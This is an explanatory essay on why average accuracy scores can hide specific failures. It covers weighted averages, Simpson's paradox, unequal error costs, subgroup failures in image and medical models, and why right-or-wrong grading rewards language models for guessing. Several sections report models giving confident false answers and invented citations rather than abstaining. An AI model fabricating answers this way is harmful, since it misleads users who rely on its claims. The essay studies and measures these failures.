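# Why average accuracy scores can hide specific, persistent failures

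## How an average score is built and what it leaves out

Developers and testers usually summarize an AI system's performance with a single number, most often an average over a set of test questions. People can use that number to rank systems and track progress across versions. But it can rise while one kind of error stays as common as before or becomes more common. This can happen for several reasons, the simplest being the arithmetic of averages, which applies even when the test has no faults.

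In October 2026 Google's language model Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Intelligence Index, a ranking published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports a score of 59, nine points more than Google's previous model, Gemini 4 Argon. One component of the index is AA-Omniscience, a test of 3,000 factual questions. Carbon answered 58% of them correctly, against 48% for Argon. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, also rose, from 4% to 11%. Carbon could answer more of the questions, but it was more likely than Argon to give a false answer when it lacked the right one. Its rate was still the second lowest of any model on the test, and far below the 50% of two leading rivals, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A reader who saw only the index score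 of 59 could not tell that Carbon's hallucination rate was low compared with other models, or that it had risen.

A headline metric is the single number people use to announce or rank a system, like the 59 above. A failure mode is one identifiable kind of error with its own cause or consequence, such as inventing a citation. A subgroup, or slice, is a part of the test data whose members share a property, such as language, hospital, or question type. The denominator of a failure rate is the set of cases checked for that failure. A persistent failure is a failure mode whose rate, under a stated denominator, does not fall from version to version even as the headline metric rises.

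A rate should be reported with its denominator, because a different denominator can give a different answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is designed to measure both whether a model recalls facts and whether it abstains when its knowledge runs out. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* calculates accuracy over all questions, but the hallucination rate over only the responses that were incorrect, partial or missing. Argon did not answer 52% of the questions correctly, and its hallucination rate of 4% on those questions equals about 2% of the whole test. Carbon did not answer 42% correctly, and its rate of 11% equals between 4% and 5% of the whole test. The number of false answers rose from about 60 for Argon to about 140 for Carbon. The rate rose under both denominators, so the failure was persistent for this one pair of versions.

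### The weighted sum

Divide a test into subgroups so that every case belongs to exactly one of them. The overall accuracy A is then

A = Σ w_g × a_g

where g stands for a subgroup, w_g (its weight) is the share of all test cases that belong to it, and a_g is the share of those cases that the system gets right. The sign Σ means that one adds up the products for all the subgroups. The weights add up to 1.

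HLE-Diamond, a test of 1,000 very hard academic questions, is a simple example because half its questions test reasoning and half test knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 78% on reasoning and 58% on knowledge, which averages to 68%. GPT-6 Astra scored 78% and 50%, which averages to 64%. The two models tie on reasoning, so the four-point gap between their averages comes entirely from an eight-point gap on knowledge, which counts for half the score.

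With unequal weights the shrinkage is much stronger. Suppose that group A makes up 95% of a test and group B 5%. A new version of the system improves from 90% to 95% in group A and drops from 70% to 50% in group B. The total goes from

0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 70 = 89.0%

to

0.95 × 95 + 0.05 × 50 = 92.75%.

The five-point gain in group A adds 4.75 points to overall accuracy, and the twenty-point loss in group B subtracts one point. In a test of 10,000 cases, errors in group A fall from 950 to 475, while errors in group B rise from 150 to 250. Even if the new version had got every case in group B wrong, overall accuracy would still have risen to 90.25%.

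Overall accuracy limits how high the error rate in a subgroup can be. Every error in a subgroup also counts as an error in the total, so the error rate in subgroup g can be no higher than (1 − A) / w_g, where A is the overall accuracy and w_g is the subgroup's share of the test. If a system has 99% accuracy overall and a subgroup makes up 5% of the test, the limit is 0.01 / 0.05, or 20%. If the subgroup makes up 1% of the test or less, there is no limit, because the system could fail every case in it and still score 99%. Rare failures, such as successful attacks on a model's safeguards, belong to subgroups this small almost by definition.

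Ranking sites often apply the same formula again, to whole tests instead of groups of questions. Artificial Analysis computes its Intelligence Index as a weighted average of nine tests, in which accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% and avoiding hallucination on the same test counts for 5%. Carbon's ten extra points of accuracy therefore added 1.0 to its index score, and its seven-point rise in hallucination rate subtracted 0.35, a loss that a small gain on any of the other tests could offset.

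The people who build an index choose its weights, and their choice affects the scores. In September 2026, Argon and GPT-6 Astra were tied on the index at 53. In late October, Artificial Analysis replaced or revised several of the tests and set new weights, after which Astra scored 57 and Argon 50.

### When the mix of cases changes

So far the weights have stayed the same while the accuracies moved. In use, the weights move too. Take a customer-service system that gets 90% of easy enquiries right and 60% of hard ones, and suppose that half of its enquiries are easy. Its accuracy is 75%. A year later a new version is slightly worse at both kinds, with 89% and 59%, but easy enquiries now make up 80% of the traffic:

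0.8 × 89 + 0.2 × 59 = 83%.

The operator sees a gain of eight points, although the system has become worse at every kind of enquiry it receives. An analyst who kept the old half-and-half weights for both versions would get 75% and then 74%, so the true effect of the new version is a one-point drop.

Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. According to *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021), Blyth named it in 1972 after a 1951 paper by Edward H. Simpson. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) describes the best-known example, from admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, for autumn 1973. The university accepted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Within individual departments the gap disappeared, and women had the higher acceptance rate in all but two of the departments in the paper's example. The overall gap arose because men and women had applied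 to the departments in different proportions.

*De-paradox Tree* (2026) also uses the name for a second pattern, in which subgroups move in different directions and only some move with the total. Groups A and B above are an example. This pattern doesn't require a change in the mix of subgroups, unlike the customer-service example, where a shift in the mix made the total move in the opposite direction from both subgroups. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) found something similar in language models that developers had adjusted to reduce one kind of bias. An analysis of all contexts together showed no harm to other groups, but an analysis by context showed significant deterioration in ambiguous contexts for questions about physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

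Test-makers also change the mix on purpose, usually for good reasons, since questions that every strong model answers correctly no longer separate one model from another. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon*, published in September 2026, reported a hallucination rate of 15% for Argon on AA-Omniscience. A month later the same model at the same setting had a rate of 4%, because the firm had removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones and corrected faulty ones. On the revised questions, Google's newer model, Carbon, fabricates more than Argon, with a rate of 11%, but comparing that figure with Argon's old 15% would suggest that it fabricates less.

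### Errors of unequal cost

Accuracy also doesn't measure how serious an error is. A right answer scores one point and a wrong answer scores none, so a misspelt street name lowers the score as much as a tenfold overdose. Breaking the score down by subgroup doesn't fix this.

Average accuracy leaves out how much harm each failure does. If failure mode k occurs at rate e_k and each such failure does harm h_k, accuracy depends only on the sum of the rates, A = 1 − Σ e_k, while the expected harm per case is Σ h_k × e_k. Accuracy and expected harm are sure to rank systems in the same order only if every h_k is the same. Suppose an older version makes minor errors in 8% of cases and severe ones in 2%, and a newer version makes them in 4% and 3%. Accuracy rises from 90% to 93%, but if a severe error does twenty times the harm of a minor one, the harm per hundred cases rises from 48 units to 64.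 The newer version does more harm overall whenever a severe error is more than four times as harmful as a minor one.

For years researchers mostly set aside the question of what average scores leave out. In *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) sampled 200 papers published between 2017 and 2021 at leading conferences on language processing, computer vision and medical imaging. Of the 195 that evaluated a model, 76 reported accuracy or a related metric such as the error rate, making this the most common type of metric. Most of the other frequent metrics also did little to distinguish between types of error. The F1 score, for example, stays the same if all the false alarms are replaced with misses. Only 31 papers tested whether their reported differences were statistically significant, and 26 gave error bars. Results by subgroup were rare,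 and the sample contained no fairness analyses.

Hutchinson and colleagues list six assumptions needed to treat accuracy as a measure of a model's fitness for use. One is that all failures are equivalent, so labeling a person as an animal counts the same as a harmless mistake. Another, which they call input myopia, is that the evaluator can disregard the input once the model has made its prediction. An evaluator who does this cannot distinguish a vision system that overlooks a pedestrian on the pavement from one that overlooks a pedestrian crossing the road.

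The survey covers research papers from before the present generation of models, and some test-makers have since dropped, at least in part, the assumption that all errors are equally serious. In one test that Artificial Analysis runs, AI agents carry out office tasks in simulated business software, and an agent that breaks a guardrail scores zero for that task, however much of the work it finished. A coding test gives zero for a change that fails any blocking check, and a legal test gives zero for a document with a material hallucination. These rules penalize serious errors heavily within a task. But averaging across tasks hides them again, because an agent that broke a guardrail and an agent that accomplished nothing both get zero for the task.

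### Three meanings of "worse"

When people say a failure has become worse, they may mean that its rate rose, that its rate stayed flat while everything else improved, or that it now makes up a larger share of the remaining errors. These claims are easy to confuse because the failure becomes more noticeable in all three cases. The table below uses invented figures to track one failure, made-up citations, in 1,000 answers from a system whose accuracy rises from 90% to 95%.

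| Version | All errors | Made-up citations | Rate over all answers | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older version | 100 | 20 | 2.0% | 20% |
| Newer version, rate rose | 50 | 30 | 3.0% | 60% |
| Newer version, rate flat | 50 | 20 | 2.0% | 40% |
| Newer version, only the share rose | 50 | 15 | 1.5% | 30% |

Made-up citations are a larger share of errors in every newer version, so a rising share is not enough to distinguish the versions. In the last row, users encounter fewer made-up citations than before. This does not count as a persistent failure because the rate still fell, though more slowly than for other errors. The flat rate does count, since the changes that improved the rest of the system did not reduce made-up citations. If more people use that newer version, the number of made-up citations in circulation goes up.

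A failure rate with a narrow denominator can mislead in the same way as a share of errors. Suppose a model answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 250 wrong and abstains on 250. Its hallucination rate, by the AA-Omniscience definition, is 50%, because it gave false answers to 250 of the 500 questions it didn't answer correctly. If its successor answers 700 correctly, gets 180 wrong and abstains on 120, the rate is 180 out of 300, or 60%. The hallucination rate has risen even though the number of false answers has dropped by more than a quarter. The number of false answers measures how often the model gives one across all questions, while the hallucination rate measures how often it does so when it lacks the correct answer.

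### What an average is good for

An average is the right basis for choosing between two systems when all errors are about equally serious and the test has the same mix of cases as the work. Under those conditions, only the number of errors matters, and the average predicts it. The average is also the figure least affected by chance. In the test of 10,000 cases above, chance alone would typically move an overall accuracy of about 90% by 0.3 points, and the accuracy of group B, which has 500 cases, by about two points.

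Researchers also use average accuracy to compare learning methods, which Hutchinson and colleagues distinguish from evaluating an application. Someone who wants to know which of two training methods generalises better can reasonably compare their accuracy on a common test set, because the errors do not yet affect any users.

When the total score and the subgroup scores favor different versions of a system, which score to use depends on the decision. *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) calls this choice a difficult problem, and *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* notes that it is sometimes reasonable to consult the aggregate and sometimes the individual case. Suppose groups A and B are letters that a company's software sorts by department, and every misdirected letter wastes two minutes of someone's time. The mailroom that handles all 10,000 letters should use the new version, because it misdirects 725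 letters, compared with 1,100 for the old one. A branch office that receives only letters from group B should keep the old version, because the new one would misdirect half of them.

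## Fabricated answers and scoring that rewards guessing

The way a test scores answers can also hide a failure, and even encourage it. A fabrication, or hallucination, is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Most tests of knowledge give zero for both a fabricated answer and "I don't know". A developer who wants a high score therefore has a reason to build a model that guesses, and the model's accuracy can rise along with the number of false answers it gives.

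### Why a guess beats an abstention

Suppose a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing. If a model has a chance p of answering a question correctly, its expected score from answering is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

and its expected score from abstaining is 0. Answering is better whenever p is above zero, however small it is. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses birthdays as an example. A model that has no information about someone's birthday still has a 1-in-365 chance of naming the right day. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that always guesses collects about 10 points and gives about 3,640 false answers. A model that always abstains gives no false answers and ranks lower.

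Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong grading, whatever a test-taker believes about which answer is right. One of the plausible answers must be right, so at least one has a chance above zero, and giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining, which always scores zero. The result also holds for models that can search the web, since a search sometimes fails to settle a question and guessing still helps the score when it does. It no longer holds when wrong answers lose points. If a wrong answer loses as much as a right one earns, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess has more than a 50% chance of being right.

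OpenAI's own models show how large the effect can be. SimpleQA is a test of 4,326 short factual questions, and OpenAI compared an older small model, o4-mini, with a newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini's accuracy is two percentage points higher, which is about 87 more right answers. It also gave roughly 2,100 more false answers, or about 24 for each additional right one. When o4-mini gave an answer, it was right 24% of the time, compared with 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. The two models differ in more than how readily they abstain, so the table doesn't measure the effect of guessing alone. But someone who saw only the accuracy column would choose the model that gives nearly three times as many false answers.

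An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had by contrast been more accurate than its predecessor, o1, but also fabricated more. OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini, which reports the models' test results at release, includes PersonQA, a set of questions about people. On these questions, o3 had an accuracy of 59%, up from 47% for o1, but its hallucination rate was 33%, up from 16%. o4-mini did worse than o1 on both measures, with 36% accuracy and a 48% hallucination rate. OpenAI said that o3 makes more claims overall, and so more accurate claims and more inaccurate ones.

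### How fabrication starts in pretraining

Scoring explains why a developer might tolerate guessing, but the tendency to fabricate starts in pretraining, the first stage of training, when a language model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining leads to false statements even if the text contains no errors.

A model can learn from many biographies that a date follows the words "was born on". If the training text never gives a particular person's birthday, the model cannot learn which date is right. A model that imitates the text well will still complete the sentence with a date, and if it spreads its probability evenly over the year, that date will be wrong 364 times in 365. By contrast, large models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns that recur constantly.

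The proof works by comparing the generation of statements with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, and write |V| and |E| for the number of statements in each. Make a test in which half the statements come from the training distribution and half are random errors from E. Then use the language model as a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model assigns it a probability above 1/|E|. If err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_iiv is the share of test statements that the classifier labels wrongly, then

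err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

where δ measures poor calibration. It is the gap between how often the model produces statements above the threshold and how often such statements occur in the training distribution. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions simply by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

The factor of two comes from errors that the classifier labels valid. Each one makes up at most 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, at least twice as much. The classifier can also reject valid statements because the model assigns them low probability. A calibrated model generates low-probability statements about as often as they occur in the training distribution. When errors far outnumber valid statements, though, valid ones can account for only a little of that output, and most of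 the rest is false.

By this argument, a pretrained model's hallucination rate on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, should be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. This builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how likely the next observation is to be something new, which uses the share of observations so far that have occurred only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

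The exact theorem, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, subtracts δ and two other corrections from the minimum. With 364 possible wrong dates and N training examples, the two corrections are 2/364 and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N. For a billion examples, each is about half a percentage point, so together they lower the minimum only from 20% to 19%. For a million examples, the minimum falls below 8%. The theorem is therefore most informative for very large training sets, which are the kind developers use.

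The theorem does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer a fixed set of questions and say "I don't know" to everything else. This program would never hallucinate, but it would predict ordinary text poorly.

The theorem also explains little about invented references. A published work usually appears in many places, such as its author's website and other people's bibliographies, so few references should occur only once in the training data. Yet models have often invented them. A later version of the work, published in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), suggests that models do this because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. This explanation is plausible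 but gives no estimate of how often a model will invent a reference.

### Why it survives later training

After pretraining, developers train models further to follow instructions and answer accurately, and several of their methods reduce hallucination. According to Kalai and colleagues, hallucination persists partly because developers use benchmark scores to choose between models and training methods. A test can therefore influence a model even if none of its questions enter the training data. They reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine graded answers, or parts of answers, as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit for that response, though possibly less than for a fair answer containing a hallucination.

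For the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues also tested whether accuracy scores would discourage a developer from adopting a method that reduces false answers. With this method, the model answers each SimpleQA question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. It gives the user the first answer if they agree and abstains otherwise. The accuracy figures below are theirs, and the shares of wrong answers are calculated from the scores they report with a one-point penalty for each error.

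| Model | Right, without the method | Right, with it | Wrong, without it | Wrong, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The method removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered each model's accuracy by 3 to 13 points, so a developer who went by accuracy alone would reject it. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question, the method improved all four models' scores.

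This shows that the incentive exists, but not how often developers have given up such a method because of it. Other experiments suggest that rewards affect how much a model guesses. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes models rewarded during training for saying "I don't know". On a set of mathematics problems, moderate rewards significantly reduced incorrect answers without severely degrading performance, particularly in larger models.

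Further support comes from *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), which tested models with questions about obscure but real artworks and research papers, and about invented ones. The models were more likely to abstain on the invented works and more likely to give false answers about the real ones. The researchers hypothesize that an obscure work leaves some trace in the training data, which gives a guess a small chance of success, whereas an invented work leaves none.

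Incentives are probably not the whole explanation, because models also overestimate how likely they are to be right and so give many false answers even when the scoring favors abstaining. In the SimpleQA experiment, all four models scored below zero without the method when the scoring deducted three or nine points per error, even though the questions stated the rule. They would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

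### How AA-Omniscience separates guesses from gaps in knowledge

A test can measure this failure only if it records abstentions. *AA-Omniscience* launched in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed those that were ambiguous or too easy. Each question has a short, exact answer. Models work without web search or other tools, under instructions to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

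A second model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorts the answers into four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct because it lacks the detail requested, and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that the model isn't certain without checking a source counts as not attempted. With c, q, i and a for the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, the two measures introduced earlier are

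accuracy = c / (c + q + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (q + i + a)

The share of all questions that get a false answer is therefore (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate.

The test also has a net score, 100 × (c − i) / (c + q + i + a), which is positive only if a model gives more right answers than wrong ones. Only three of the 36 models at launch had a positive score, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A model that abstained on every question would have scored zero and come fourth, but even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

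The launch results show why none of these measures is enough alone. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, and Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81% and Grok 4's was 64%. GPT-5 therefore gave false answers to about 49% of all questions, compared with 39% for Grok 4. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, 26%, but its accuracy was only 16%, so it still gave more false answers (about 22% of all questions) than correct ones.

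### Three pairs of OpenAI models

An outside aggregator compiled AA-Omniscience results for several later OpenAI models from Artificial Analysis's records. The last two columns below are calculated from the aggregator's figures for accuracy and hallucination rate.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as share of all questions | Abstained or partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37.7% | 51.9% | 32.3% | 30.0% |
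| GPT-5.2 | 44.3% | 81.2% | 45.2% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40.3% | 82.2% | 49.1% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.4% | 92.2% | 37.4% | 3.2% |

These second-hand figures are best read as approximate. The GPT-5 figures are within about a point of the launch results. The GPT-5.1 figures imply a net score of about 5.4, higher than the launch winner's 4.8, so they probably come from a later run or a revised set of questions. The models may also have run at different reasoning settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. When Fan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 about legal cases, its hallucination rate was 46% with reasoning switched off and 26% at the high setting.

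From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, accuracy rose by 6.6 points and false answers by 12.9 points. On a test of 6,000 questions, that is about 400 more right answers and 770 more wrong ones. The share of questions on which the model abstained or was only partly correct fell by almost 20 points. If the whole change came from guessing on those questions, about one guess in three was right. False answers became more common under both denominators, even though accuracy improved and OpenAI had reported fewer errors from GPT-5.2 than from GPT-5.1 on users' queries.

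GPT-5.2 has a slightly lower hallucination rate than GPT-5, the model before GPT-5.1, and the share of all questions it answers falsely is four percentage points lower. GPT-5.1 was unusually cautious, so the results across the three models look more like a temporary improvement than a steady decline.

The two measures moved in opposite directions between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The hallucination rate rose by ten points, to 92%, so the newer model almost never abstained when it lacked the answer. But it lacked the answer far less often, and the share of all questions it answered falsely fell from 49% to 37%. Someone who asks it the same mix of questions will therefore get fewer false answers than before, while someone who asks mostly about subjects it doesn't know will get more.

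According to the aggregator's figures, both the hallucination rate and the share of false answers fell from GPT-5.6 Terra to GPT-6.1 Terra, which belong to another line of OpenAI models. OpenAI's models have therefore shown all three patterns in just over a year, and a user could not have predicted which one to expect from a rise in accuracy alone.

### How low the rate can go

The newest results show that developers can greatly reduce this failure, at least for short factual questions. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Carbon and then Command A+, at 14%. At launch, the lowest rate was 26%, from Claude 4.5 Haiku, which was only a third as accurate as Argon.

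Easier questions probably do not explain this progress, since the October revision of the test lowered most models' net scores. Memorisation of the published questions probably does not explain it either, since net scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models.

A low hallucination rate can come with fewer correct answers. Claude Fable 5.1 has an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so it must answer about 22% of the questions falsely, which makes its hallucination rate roughly 69%. Argon answers 48% correctly and about 2% falsely, so its net score is also about 46. Per hundred questions, Fable 5.1 gives 20 more right answers than Argon and 20 more wrong ones. A trivia player might prefer Fable 5.1, while a pharmacist would have good reason to prefer Argon. The net score doesn't show this difference because each false answer cancels one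 right answer.

Carbon has the best net score, 54, because it gained ten points of accuracy over Argon while adding fewer than three points of false answers. That is a much better tradeoff than GPT-5.2 made over GPT-5.1, where false answers grew about twice as fast as right ones. So a model can become more knowledgeable without guessing at nearly every question it can't answer, although these results don't show how Google achieved this.

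### Long conversations and web search

People often ask for explanations that contain several claims, then ask follow-up questions. To test models on such conversations, Fan and colleagues wrote 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. Another model played the user and asked two follow-up questions, so each conversation had three turns, and the tested model had to cite sources for its factual claims. For the legal, research and medical questions, the researchers sampled up to five claims from each answer, and an automated judge checked them against the cited sources, reading the full text where it could. A claim counted as a hallucination if its source didn't exist or didn't support it. In programming, a whole answer failed if it relied on software packages or functions that didn't exist.

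The rates were much higher than on most earlier tests. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in 60.0% of cases without web search and 30.2% with it. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on, the rates were 53.8% and 38.2%. These are averages over the four subjects, and they conceal areas where web search didn't help:

| Model | Legal cases | Research | Medical guidelines | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
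| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |

Search cut Opus 4.5's hallucination rate by more than half on research questions, but its rate on programming questions rose by three points. GPT-5.2's rate on legal cases rose by two points. With 600 programming answers and at most 1,500 legal claims per model, chance could easily produce rises of this size, so they don't show that search did harm. But a lawyer using GPT-5.2 had no reason to expect the average improvement.

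Search also prevented one kind of hallucination, faulty references, far more effectively than another, content that the source doesn't support. On research questions, the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, while the share with unsupported content fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2, faulty references fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but unsupported content fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. The unsupported claims that GPT-5.2 made with search usually cited a real source, so a reader who checks only whether the source exists will miss most of these errors. Fan and colleagues suggest that the errors persisted partly because the models could not directly open PDF files, the format of many research papers.

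The automated judge makes mistakes too. On about 120 claims from research answers, it agreed with two human annotators on 97% of references but only 88% of content judgments. The humans agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content judgments. These errors could shift a rate by several points, but they probably don't explain the large differences between results with and without search.

Hallucination rates tended to rise as conversations went on, except in programming. A model processes the whole conversation before each reply, including its own earlier mistakes, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers reappeared later. In programming the rate fell, perhaps because users' requests narrowed from building something to fixing one function. Tests made up of single, separate questions can't detect either effect.

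More capable models generally did better in these conversations. With reasoning on and no search, the average false-claim rate was 64.8% for GPT-5 and 53.8% for GPT-5.2. AA-Omniscience also showed a lower share of false answers for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-5, though by a smaller margin. However, the two tests measure different things. *HalluHard* measures the share of a model's claims that are false. It doesn't count declining to answer as a separate outcome, so it doesn't measure how often a model would have done better to abstain.

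### Invented citations in court

Invented legal citations are perhaps the best-known example of AI fabrication outside tests. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains the main public tracker, the AI Hallucination Cases database. It collects decisions in which a court or tribunal dealt with material made up by AI, most often citations to cases that don't exist. The database had a little over a hundred entries in late May 2025 and several hundred by the end of that year.

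The number of entries depends on how many filings people prepare with AI, how often those filings still contain an invented citation after any checks by lawyers, and how often a court notices one and mentions it in a decision. This growth alone therefore doesn't show that AI systems invent citations more often than they used to.

A hypothetical example shows how these factors combine. In one year, lawyers prepare 10,000 filings with AI, 2% of them contain an invented citation, and courts detect a quarter of those. That gives 200 faulty filings and 50 recorded cases. The next year, lawyers prepare 60,000 filings with AI and only 1% contain an invented citation, but judges have learned to look for them and detect half. That gives 600 faulty filings and 300 recorded cases. The number of recorded cases has grown sixfold, although the share of filings with an invented citation has halved.

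A decision may also come months after the filing, and the lawyer may have used an old or free model, so this year's entries are weak evidence about this year's best systems. Tests that give the same requests to successive models are a better way to measure the rate of invented references, which has fallen in such tests.

The count is still useful because opposing lawyers and judges have to spend time on each faulty filing they find, and in the example courts receive three times as many as before. To learn whether the rate is changing, researchers would need to draw a random sample of filings each year, check every citation, and find out which filings lawyers had prepared with AI.

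## Subgroup errors within a population average

Developers usually train a model to minimize its average error on the training data, so a small group has as little weight in training as it does in the final score. A model can finish training with excellent overall accuracy but a high error rate in one group. Whether later improvements reduce that group's errors depends on the cause of those errors.

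### How training leaves a small group behind

For each training example, the training program computes a loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. It then adjusts the model to lower the average loss. Like the overall accuracy in the first section, this average weights each group by its share of the examples. If a group makes up 1% of the data, a change that lowers the loss by 0.02 on all other examples will lower the average even if it raises that group's loss by 1.

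Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built an image task called Waterbirds to study this effect. They placed photographed birds on new backgrounds and trained a model to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appeared against water and most landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land.

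The background is a useful cue in this task because it predicts the right answer for most images. A model that relies on it will tend to misclassify the 56 exceptions, but they make up only 1.2% of the data, so it could get all of them wrong and still reach 98.8% accuracy in training. A large network can then remove those errors by memorizing the 56 images, without learning what distinguishes a waterbird from a landbird. The memorized images don't help it classify a new picture of a duck in a field, and the background points to the wrong answer.

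The results fit this explanation. A model trained in the standard way classified every training image correctly, including those in the smallest group. On new images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% in the group where it did worst.

Sagawa and colleagues also trained models to recognize hair color in photographs of celebrities. The smallest group, blond men, made up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. The table compares three ways of training on both tasks. The "strong penalty" discourages large parameter values, which makes it harder for a model to memorize individual images.

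| Training method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Hair color, average | Hair color, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, standard settings | 97.3% | 60.0% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Average loss, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Worst-group loss, strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% | 93.5% | 86.7% |

On the hair-color task, adding the penalty raised average accuracy by one point and lowered worst-group accuracy by three. A three-point drop in a small group could be chance, but the penalty clearly did nothing to fix the problem. On Waterbirds, it made the problem much worse. The model could no longer reach a perfect training score by memorizing examples, so it lost accuracy where errors lowered the average least.

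The last row shows group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimizes the average loss of the worst-performing group instead of the average loss over all examples. With standard settings, this made no difference on hair color, because a model that has memorized every image has almost no loss left in any group. Combined with the penalty, group DRO more than doubled worst-group accuracy on hair color, though average accuracy was 1.3 points lower than with standard training. A developer who chose among the three hair-color models by average accuracy would pick the one with the lowest worst-group accuracy.

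The same thing happened with text. In a task where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, words such as "never" often signal a contradiction. A model trained in the standard way was 82.5% accurate on average and 65.7% accurate in its worst group. Group DRO, with training stopped early to limit memorization, raised worst-group accuracy to 77.7% and lowered average accuracy to 81.4%.

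### Groups without labels

Group DRO works only if someone has recorded which group each training example belongs to. Medical datasets often lack these records, since a label such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumor that look different and carry different risks. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term hidden stratification for such unrecognized subgroups.

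Their most serious example concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. They examined an existing model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist who reviewed the model's mistakes noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labeled each pneumothorax case in the test set by whether a drain was visible, and 80% had one.

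The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random X-ray with the condition than to a random one without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Doctors had already treated the patients with drains, so the model did worst on those who still needed treatment and whose lives could be at risk. Four fifths of the pneumothorax cases in the test had a drain, so a new version could raise the overall score considerably just by getting better at spotting drains.

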